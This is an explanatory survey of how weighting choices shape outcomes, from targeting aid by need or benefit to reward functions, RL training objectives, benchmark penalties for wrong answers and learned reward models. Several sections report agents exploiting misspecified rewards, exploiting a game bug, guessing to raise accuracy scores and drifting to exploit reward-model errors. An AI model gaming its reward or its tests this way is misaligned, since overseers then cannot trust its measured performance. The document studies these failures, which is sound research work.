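Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked for a general relationship between risk and gain in five trials. These tested capital grants for very poor families in India, job training in the United States, a liquorice gargle against sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small kindergarten classes in Tennessee. In most of the trials, people at higher risk appeared to gain more on average, though the uncertainty was large. The job training trial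 showed no visible relationship. Choosing people by risk would probably work better than choosing them at random in most of these programmes, but estimated gains differed greatly among people at the same level of risk.

### Noise in the estimates

People who favour targeting by effect argue that a programme exists to improve lives, not to reach the people at highest risk, so a place is wasted on someone it can't help, however great that person's need. The practical objection is that effects are much harder to predict than needs. An agency can estimate baseline risk from ordinary records made before the programme began. To estimate effects, it needs a trial or records in which it can account for everything that influenced who received help. Even then, nobody observes the same person both with and without help.

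In the student experiment, detecting that one group of students responds a little more to reminders than another requires far more data than detecting that it applies less often. Among 200 similar students, half of whom received reminders, the application rate of those who didn't would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The difference in application rates between the two halves would have a standard error of about 7 points, which is as large as the average effect of the reminders.

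Athey and colleagues found their estimates noisy even with data on tens of thousands of students. Real differences in effect between students were about 55 to 79 percent as large as the model predicted. In one analysis of the 2017 data, the quarter of students with the highest predicted effects gained slightly less than the next quarter, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Most trials are much smaller. The five that Sharma and Wilder used had between 236 and 3,712 participants after data cleaning. Ranking by predicted effect was clearly better than ranking by risk only in the largest trial, which was on class sizes. In the other four, the uncertainty was too great to tell which rule was better.

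Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better model by using people's actual outcomes to help rank them. Ranking by effect now did clearly better in all five trials, and usually still did better when they distorted the data to imitate records from outside a trial. No agency could use this method, since it requires knowing the outcomes in advance. It probably also overstates the benefit of ranking by effect, because a person who did well by chance both moves up the list and adds to the measured gain. The simulation is best read as an upper limit on what better data could achieve.

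The statistical method also affects how much need and predicted benefit overlap. When Haushofer and colleagues replaced their machine-learning method with ordinary linear regression, the overlap between the most deprived half of households and the half predicted to gain most rose from 26 to 59 percent. But the regression predicted more than twice the gain that the households it selected actually had. An agency that relied on it might have wrongly concluded that there was little conflict between targeting need and targeting benefit.

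Athey and colleagues used the easier prediction but avoided the wrong ranking. They predicted each student's baseline chance of applying and assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. A reminder that raises a 50 percent chance to 57 percent would raise a 5 percent chance only to 6.5 percent, and a 95 percent chance only to 96.2 percent. The university should therefore first remind the students in the middle, whose chances would rise most. With half of the students reminded, this rule achieved about 75 percent of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 68 percent for the more flexible model of effects. The rule still needed the trial, because records of past applications could not show whether students at the bottom, middle or top would respond most. It might fail for a programme whose effects do not follow this pattern.

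### How much weight the worst-off receive

Better data would not settle the whole dispute, because some people think the worst-off have a claim to help even if others would gain more. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out that employment agencies often aim to find and assist the people in greatest need instead of raising average employment. The researchers therefore judge a prediction system by the share of the worst-off it finds, regardless of how much each person gains.

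Official guidance can also support predicting either benefit or need. Liu and colleagues cite guidance that courts should impose the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably ensure defendants appear and the community stays safe. Choosing those conditions depends on their effects, and so on benefit. Other guidance reserves scarce community resources for the defendants judged least likely to succeed, which ranks them by need.

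Targeting by effect can also reinforce existing disadvantages. In Kenya, widows and households with few working-age adults gained less from the transfers. Haushofer and colleagues warn that groups facing discrimination may be less able to use help, so a rule that prioritises large gains could favour people who have other advantages.

Giving more weight to gains for worse-off people puts the two views on a single scale. In the housing example, Erik would gain 10 points and Hugo 30, so Erik should get Hugo's place if saving Erik's home counts more than three times as much as saving Hugo's. Haushofer and colleagues valued an extra dollar for someone who consumes y dollars a year at e^(−αy). If α is zero, every dollar counts the same, and a larger α gives the poor more weight. The table shows which households a planner who judges by consumption would choose for the transfers. The second column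 uses a difference of $400 a year, roughly the gap in consumption per person between the two halves.

| α | Value of a dollar to someone $400 a year poorer | Recipients from the most deprived half | Recipients from the half that gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 26% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 times | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 20 times | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 400 times | 96% | 29% |

An experiment in Nairobi put α at about 0.001, a value at which the planner would follow neither pure rule. But it measured how people gamble with their own money, and a government may reasonably care more about equality than this implies. In the final version of the paper, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". However, the results changed considerably during revision. At the highest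 α, the share of recipients from the most deprived half rose from 36 percent in the 2022 draft to 96 percent in the final version.

Sharma and Wilder asked how large the weights must be for targeting by need to do better than targeting by benefit. They compared the weight on a person at the 75th percentile of risk with the weight on a person at the 25th. The figures below come from data they deliberately biased by removing the 10% of treated people who seemed to gain most and the 10% of untreated people who seemed to have least to gain.

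| Trial | Weight ratio needed, realistic predictions | Weight ratio needed, simulated accurate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in India | 1 | 70 |
| Job training | None below 100 | 26 |
| Sore throat | 1 | 55 |
| Acupuncture | 4.5 | 43 |
| Small classes | 4.5 | None below 100 |

A ratio of 1 means that targeting by need did at least as well with no extra weight on people at high risk. With realistic predictions, the better rule therefore varied from trial to trial, and the estimates were often too noisy to tell which was better. With accurate estimates of the effects, only someone who gave high-risk people at least 26 times the weight would have preferred to target by need.

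Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that such ratios will not persuade someone who believes the worst-off have a claim regardless of how much they would gain. For everyone else, the weight is part of the specification, and an agency that ranks by need or by effect alone has chosen a weight without stating it. An agency with more than one programme could also follow Haushofer and colleagues' suggestion to give cash to the households that can make the most of it and use other programmes to remove whatever prevents the poorest from benefiting. Athey and colleagues similarly propose using estimated effects to find the students whom reminders do not help, so that the university can design something better for them.

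## Scoring rules and reward functions written by designers

An agency that gives extra weight to gains for the worst-off is choosing how many points each result earns. Designers make the same kind of choice when they write a reward function or a marking scheme by hand, such as how many late arrivals are as bad as one crash, or how to score a wrong answer relative to no answer. Many of these numbers look like technical settings, and some have little effect, but others determine which problems a language model learns to solve or which company's model comes top of a ranking.

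### Rewards that are slightly wrong

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine slightly wrong reward functions for four simulators: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each function and scored them by the true reward. Some of the functions gave the right terms the wrong weights. Others used a different measure of the same idea, and one applied its measure to too small an area.

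| Simulator | What is wrong with the reward | Type of error | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed, not commuting time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near a junction | Area | Yes | Yes |
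| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | Weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk, not cost | Measure | Yes | No |

Only one of the four wrong weights did harm, compared with three of the four wrong measures. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because an ingredient with too little weight still has some effect on the agent's reward.

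Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their agents by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger agents tended to earn more of the reward they trained on and less of the true reward. In four cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain size. When the reward was average speed, for example, small agents let their cars join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp, as in the later tests by Laidlaw and colleagues. A designer who tested this reward on a small agent would have seen nothing wrong with it.

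In the pandemic simulator, the agent could tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions, on a scale of five levels. Larger agents tightened them earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy scored very well on the reward they trained on. But people would have faced strict rules when they could see few signs of infection, and the reward left out the political damage this would cause.

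Larger agents did not always do worse. When the reward penalised shooting in Riverraid, they flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points in the game, although some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level. More training could also do harm even when making the agent larger did not. For example, when the reward gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued.

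The same insulin policy could fail in one paper and succeed in another, depending on which goal counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues assumed a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, including the cost of emergency visits. At their prices, one visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so a visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger agent reduced the patient's health risk more than the smaller one, but it used so much extra insulin that its treatment cost more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues later treated health as the true goal and the cost of insulin as a distraction from it.

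In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the wrong reward was positively correlated with the true one, even after training had made the system's behavior worse.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of an agent people had already approved. Each of their three detectors did little better than guessing on at least one task, with an AUROC below 0.6. On the pandemic task, one detector reached 0.88 and another only 0.45.

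### How designers settle on a reward

Mistakes of this kind also appear in rewards designed for real research. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight simple checks for reward functions, applied them to published work on self-driving cars, and found flaws in nearly all of the rewards.

Designers can find some flaws in a reward function with simple arithmetic before any training. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 100 points for a crash, and earns nothing while parked. Driving then scores higher than parking as long as the car averages less than one crash per 100 kilometres, so a penalty that may look severe still favours driving at crash rates nobody would accept. If the designers want the car to stay parked unless it can average a million kilometres per crash, the penalty has to be a million points.

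*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that research on autonomous driving still paid too little attention to reward design. It adds that the aims of driving conflict with one another and that the right balance depends on the region, the weather and the type of road, so one fixed set of weights may not suit every journey.

Designers often choose the numbers in a reward function by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues describe how experts replace a reward given only for success with one that gives more frequent feedback, then adjust it by hand until the agent learns quickly and performs well on the real task.

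One danger is that the designer overfits the reward to the learning algorithm and settings used to test it. Another algorithm may then find a different way to earn the points. Pan and colleagues found that a reward that worked with a small agent could fail with a large one. A second danger is that experts judge whether each step deserves its points, while the agent maximises the total, as the robot that never left its maze did. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists trial-and-error design as a source of misalignment, alongside reward shaping and discounting.

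### Three objectives from one reward

When a language model learns mathematics or programming, a computer can often check its answers, so developers don't need a learned reward model. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, but developers still make design choices about the reward through the training algorithm.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe a procedure that many algorithms share. The developer picks a prompt, has the model write several answers, marks them right or wrong, and adjusts the model according to the marks. The algorithms differ in how much weight they give each answer. Their designers usually present these weights as a way to reduce noise in training, but Davis and Recht show that the weights also change what training maximises.

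Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, gives every right answer the same weight, which maximises the average of p over all prompts.

*Rejection sampling* discards the wrong answers and averages over the right ones. If only one answer in ten is right, that answer counts ten times as much as it would under REINFORCE. In general, if p is the probability of a right answer, the algorithm weights a small gain in p by 1/p. Since 1/p is the slope of log p, rejection sampling maximises the average of log p.

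*GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a right answer. A small gain in p is therefore weighted by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of 2 arcsin √p. The factor of 2 doesn't change the best policy, so GRPO in effect maximises the average of arcsin √p.

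The table shows how much each algorithm values a small gain in p, compared with REINFORCE.

| Current success rate | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.01 | 10 |

Rejection sampling puts most of its weight on prompts that the model usually fails. GRPO also gives those prompts extra weight, but it puts just as much on perfecting the model's answers to prompts it almost always gets right.

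These differences can reverse the ranking of two policies. Policy A below solves each of two prompts half the time, while policy B is much better at the first prompt and worse at the second. Policies C and D are a second example.

| Policy | Success on prompt 1 | Success on prompt 2 | Sum of p | Sum of arcsin √p | Sum of log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.57 | −1.39 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.71 | −1.71 |
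| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 2.21 | −0.45 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.36 | −0.69 |

REINFORCE and GRPO both rank B above A, but rejection sampling ranks A higher because B does so badly on the second prompt. REINFORCE and rejection sampling rank C above D, but GRPO ranks D higher because D is always right on the first prompt, even though it gives fewer right answers overall. All three functions rise with p, so they always give the same ranking on a single prompt. Their rankings can differ only when the model does better on one prompt and worse on another, just as taking square roots changed which gamble was best but not which prize was best.

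Rejection sampling matches log p exactly only in the limit of many answers per prompt. With M answers, Davis and Recht show that it maximises

log p + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) + (1 − p)^(M+1)/(M + 1) + (1 − p)^(M+2)/(M + 2) + …

With one answer per prompt, this expression equals p, so the algorithm has the same objective as REINFORCE. With two answers, policy A scores 1.75 and policy B 1.78, so B is still better. With three, A scores 2.33 and B 2.27, so A is better. A developer might raise the number of answers from two to three just because a bigger computer has become available, and that would change which policy is best.

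GRPO has a similar hidden setting. Developers add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant brings the objective closer to plain p.

Davis and Recht doubt that the choice is very important. If the model can learn to answer every prompt correctly, doing so is the best policy under all of these functions. They compare the debate over algorithms to an older one in statistics about two ways of penalising classification errors, which give similar results with enough data. They see no reason to prefer any function to plain p, though they expect the best choice to vary with the task.

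Their argument is correct for a model that can master all its prompts. But developers often train on problems that the model cannot yet solve reliably, and they stop before it has learned everything it could. The model may then have to give up some success on one prompt for more on another. Davis and Recht's paper is purely mathematical, so it does not measure how often this happens in practice. It does give a recipe for turning any smooth function of p into weights for the answers, which lets developers choose the trade-off deliberately.

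No choice of function helps with a prompt that the model never answers correctly, because these algorithms have no correct answers to learn from.

### Dividing by length

The original form of GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer. This averaging stops long answers from dominating the training, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also changes what the model learns about length.

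Two wrong answers to the same prompt, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, deserve the same penalty, say −1. Dividing that penalty by the answer's length gives each token −0.01 in the short answer but only −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages the long mistake less. Among right answers, training favors short ones because each of their tokens receives more credit.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the division makes answers longer during training, especially wrong ones. When they removed it, along with the division by the standard deviation, the model used fewer tokens and reasoned roughly as well as before. Some of the growth in length that people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning therefore came from the averaging.

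### What a wrong answer should cost

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Any reward that depends only on how often the model is right has this flaw. A model that doesn't know a stranger's birthday does best by naming a date, since a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

To change this, the designer has to score wrong answers and refusals differently. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose c points. If the model's answer is right with probability q, it expects q − (1 − q)c points from answering. This is more than 0 only if

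q > c/(1 + c)

A designer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t can set the penalty c so that c/(1 + c) = t, which gives c = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50 percent requires a penalty of 1 point, 75 percent requires 3 points and 90 percent requires 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most of the tests developers compete on have no penalty for wrong answers and so reward confident guessing. They propose that the instructions for each question state how confident the model should be before it answers. The right threshold depends on the use. A quiz player may want the model's best guess, while a nurse checking a dose would rather the model decline to answer than guess.

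The rule works only if the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. A model that is 90 percent confident but right only 60 percent of the time will answer when the threshold is 75 percent. It then loses an average of 0.6 points per question (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), so it would score higher by not answering.

### One test, several rankings

A test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis shows how much this choice matters for current models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and refusals count as zero. A wrong answer therefore loses 1 point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 percent for answering.

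Accuracy and the net score ranked models differently when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test. xAI's Grok 4 had the most right answers, but Anthropic's models led on the net score because they guessed less often. In a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Claude Opus 5 took the first three places in the same order on both measures, because the model with the most right answers also had the fewest wrong ones of the three.

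By the end of October 2026, the two measures again ranked different models first. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, but a net score of 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported the highest net score, 54, for a Google model with an accuracy of 58 percent.

The published figures are enough to work out roughly how many questions each model got wrong and what it would have scored with a different penalty.

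| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if a wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4% | 54 | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 30 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 ranks first and Argon last. Carbon overtakes Fable when the penalty exceeds about 0.6 points. Argon overtakes Carbon at around four or five points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 80 percent. At nine points, the ranking is the reverse of the ranking by accuracy.

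The last column scores the models' present answers under a stricter rule, assuming that they would give the same answers whatever the penalty. A model that adapted to losing nine points for each mistake might refuse more questions, so the column doesn't show how well each model could do under that rule.

Not all newer models have become more cautious. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. But when GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59 percent of the time instead of declining to answer. A model that guesses this often would need an accuracy of about 71 percent to match Carbon's net score.

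Changing the questions has made much less difference than changing the penalty. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, net scores fell by 2 points on average but otherwise mostly matched the old ones. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991. Models near the top could still change places, but swapping questions is unlikely to move a model from first place to last.

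The firm also uses the results in its overall Intelligence Index, but scores them by another rule. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10 percent of the index. Another 5 percent depends on the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Of the 15 points available, Carbon would earn about 10.3, Argon 9.6, Opus 5.5 9.0 and Fable 5.1 8.4. Argon, which ties for last among the four on the net score, comes second under this rule.

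This rule can lower a model's score when the model answers more questions correctly and makes no more mistakes. Consider an imaginary model that gets 70 percent of the questions right and 24 percent wrong, and refuses the other 6 percent. Its hallucination rate is 24/30, or 80 percent, so it earns 7 points for accuracy and 1 point for avoiding hallucination. If it then correctly answers a sixth of the questions it used to refuse, its accuracy rises to 71 percent. But its hallucination rate also rises, to 24/29 or about 83 percent, because the same number of mistakes is divided by a smaller number of questions that it didn't answer correctly. Its combined score falls from 8.00 to 7.96.

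## Rewards learned from human and machine judgments

Developers who fit a reward model to judgments, instead of writing a scoring rule by hand, must still choose what to ask the judges, which model to fit and how to combine its score with other signals. Any of these choices can change the resulting policy, even if the judges' opinions stay the same.

### Ratings and comparisons

A developer can ask people to rate each answer on a scale or to pick the better of two answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on the same answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Judges rated single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, so an answer rated 5 beats one rated 4.

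| Result for a pair of answers | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Winner in one format, tie in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues summarise this as disagreement in about 60 percent of cases. In most of those cases, one format gives a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising because a seven-point scale often can't separate two answers that a reader likes almost equally. Opposite winners are rarer overall, but when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34 percent of the time for people and 38 percent of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

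The format may not be the main reason that human ratings and comparisons disagree. When a fourth person compared pairs that three others had already compared, they matched the majority 62.7 percent of the time, counting half a point if only one side called a tie. By the same scoring, human ratings and comparisons matched 63.1 percent of the time. Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as asking another person the same question. But GPT-3.5-Turbo also contradicted itself across formats, so differences between people can't be the whole explanation.

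The pairs of answers on which comparisons and ratings disagreed tended to be close in quality, and the feedback format seems to affect which feature decides between them. In one case, the people comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people rating them marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

Bansal and colleagues then fitted one reward model to GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another to its comparisons. They used each in a *best-of-n* policy, in which the chatbot writes n answers (here 64) and returns the one the reward model scores highest. People judged the results against answers from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised the chatbot's win rate.

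| How people judged the results | Reward model fitted to ratings | Reward model fitted to comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing answers | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By rating answers | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Under each format, the policy trained in that format scores higher. The reversal is weak evidence, because a gap of 0.7 points on 553 test instructions could easily be chance. An advantage of about six points disappeared when people gave ratings instead, which is a clearer result. A developer who trains and tests in the same format could therefore overestimate the improvement.

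### Answers without an opinion behind them

Both formats assume that the judge has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that judges often have none. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

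In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, the same person sometimes gives the same answer very different scores. One annotator scored the same routine chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which thought comes first.

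In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored. In 136 of them, or 20 percent, the scores were at least 15 points apart. Of these 136 pairs, 44 were exact repeats. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 conflicts to the person having no real preference, 14 to a preference formed on the spot, four to task mistakes and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These labels are the researchers' interpretation, and they cover only cases chosen because the scores conflicted, so they don't show that most recorded scores lack a real preference behind them.

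A developer can discard a random score for a greeting because it contains no information. The two scores for the Kanye West answer are informative if the developer can find out which consideration each one reflects. Repeating a question won't reveal every problem, because two annotators may each answer consistently while one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

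Discarding unreliable annotators can also change the target. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points lower on average. For 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

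Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards permissiveness among inconsistent annotators. But a person who rates every dangerous request 100 will always look consistent, so some of the correlation may come from how they measured consistency. Removing annotators also makes the majority less stable, whichever annotators are removed. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models. Their figures do show that a routine quality check can change which requests a system learns to treat as harmful.

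### Reward models with equal accuracy

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of test pairs that it ranks in the same order as the annotators. Two reward models can have the same accuracy and still disagree often. If each agrees with the annotators on 70 percent of pairs and their errors are independent, they disagree with each other on 42 percent of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If they never err on the same pair, they disagree on 60 percent.

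In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this disagreement directly. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the sample of training text. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, all fitted to the same judgments.

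The reward models had almost identical accuracy. On a chatbot task, the largest ones averaged 69.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models built on different original copies each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Two random picks would differ 94 percent of the time, so the models still agreed much more often than chance. Reward models built on the same copy agreed more. In a summarisation task, training a policy with RLHF made the reward models disagree more about its answers, because the policy had moved away from the kind of answers they had learned from.

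Reward models have improved since then. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), the best ones now match the annotators on 94 percent of pairs in RewardBench, a standard test. Two models that accurate can disagree on at most 12 percent of the test pairs, but the test is weaker evidence about answers unlike those in it.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" All ten rankings were positively correlated, but some differed widely. One model gave its highest scores to variations of "love", while another from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The first model's lowest-scoring tokens were slurs and words for violence, and the second's were mostly scraps of computer code.

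Replacing "greatest" with "best" in the question hardly changed the scores. Asking for the "worst" thing did not simply reverse them, and a few replies, such as "depends", scored well on both the positive and the negative question. When the question asked for the best thing, most of the models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators only which answer is better may leave reward models poor at grading harmful answers, but they did not test this by asking annotators which answer is worse.

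The developer of the "love" and "freedom" models trained them on the same data but started from different language models, called *base models*. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this explained the difference. They trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using identical judgments and settings. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "family".

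The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Training on more comparisons helped, and about 100,000 seemed to be enough to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but they did not close the gap with a third base model, Qwen. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's training method deliberately preserved more of the base model. A developer who picks a base model for its price or speed may therefore also be picking some of the values the reward model will favor. However, the evidence comes from one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues did not test whether the difference carries over to chatbots trained on these reward models.

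Even reward models with the same base can give different scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, attached ten scoring layers to one shared model and trained them on the same data with the same settings. The ten scores for a given answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2 points. The margin between the preferred answer and the rejected one also varied, so the layers differed by more than a constant. This spread does not prove that the layers ranked answers differently, because a layer that doubled every score would add to the spread without changing any ranking.

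A policy can also change for reasons unrelated to its reward. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only how the software split each training batch into smaller pieces. The objective was mathematically identical, but the computer rounded its calculations differently, and these small differences could grow into large differences in behaviour. Developers comparing two reward models therefore need several training runs with each before attributing a change in the policy to the reward.

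### Same order, different gaps

Two reward models can even agree on the order of every pair of answers and still produce different policies. To see why, it helps to know where the scores come from. Developers usually fit them to comparisons with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A gap of 0 corresponds to an even split, a gap of 1 to 73 percent of people preferring A, and a gap of 2.2 to 90 percent.

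The gap therefore reflects how many people prefer an answer, not how much better they think it is. If nine people in ten slightly prefer a tidier layout, the gap is 2.2. If one answer contains a dangerous mistake but only six people in ten notice and choose the other, the gap is 0.4. (The formula is also an assumption about how people choose, and a wrong assumption can distort the scores.)

Gaps affect the final policy because training with a KL penalty of strength β scales each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β). Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the example of a chatbot that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user prefers the neutral reply. With β = 1, the result depends on the size of the gap:

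| Gap in favour of the neutral reply | Neutral replies after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2.2 | 50% |
| 3 | 69% |

The user in this example values the neutral reply at 2 and the other at 1. Yet a reward model that exaggerates the gap to 3 serves the user better than one that reports the true gap of 1, because it overcomes more of the chatbot's initial tendency. Wang and colleagues prove that when scores must stay between two fixed limits, the best reward model for the user gives the maximum score to every answer above some threshold and the minimum to every answer below it. But exaggeration also magnifies any errors in the scores.

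The same arithmetic shows how answers given without an opinion can affect a policy. Suppose 90 percent of people prefer the neutral reply, so the gap is 2.2 and half of the chatbot's replies become neutral. Now suppose a third of the annotators click at random. The recorded share falls to 76.7 percent, the gap shrinks to 1.2, and only 27 percent of the replies become neutral. The random clicks favoured neither reply, and most annotators still chose the neutral one, but the share of neutral replies from the chatbot nearly halved. Weakening the KL penalty could compensate, but if people click at random more often on some topics than others, no single setting would be right for every topic.

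Gaps also affect how fast a policy learns. Suppose it writes answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise. Training raises the preference for A at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

so a gap one tenth the size produces learning that is initially one tenth as fast. Rescaling all the scores would fix this in a two-answer case, but not always when there are more. One reward model might give a good answer 1, a mediocre answer 0 and gibberish −1, while another gives them 1, 0.99 and −1. The order and the range are the same. But a policy that almost never writes gibberish gets hardly any signal from the second model.

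Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, express this in terms of the variance of scores across the answers a policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10.

In their main experiment, they used a large existing reward model as the true reward. They trained a small chatbot on that reward, on five learned approximations of it, and on a version that ranked answers in the same order but shrank the gaps between scores. The table shows four of these seven rewards. Accuracy is measured on pairs of the chatbot's own answers.

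| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the chatbot's own answers | 66% | 0.63 |
| Learned from other models' answers | 59% | 0.31 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.26 |
| True order with squeezed gaps | 100% | 0.11 |

The squeezed version had perfect accuracy, but it improved the chatbot much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. But with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall as the policy began to exploit errors in the learned reward.

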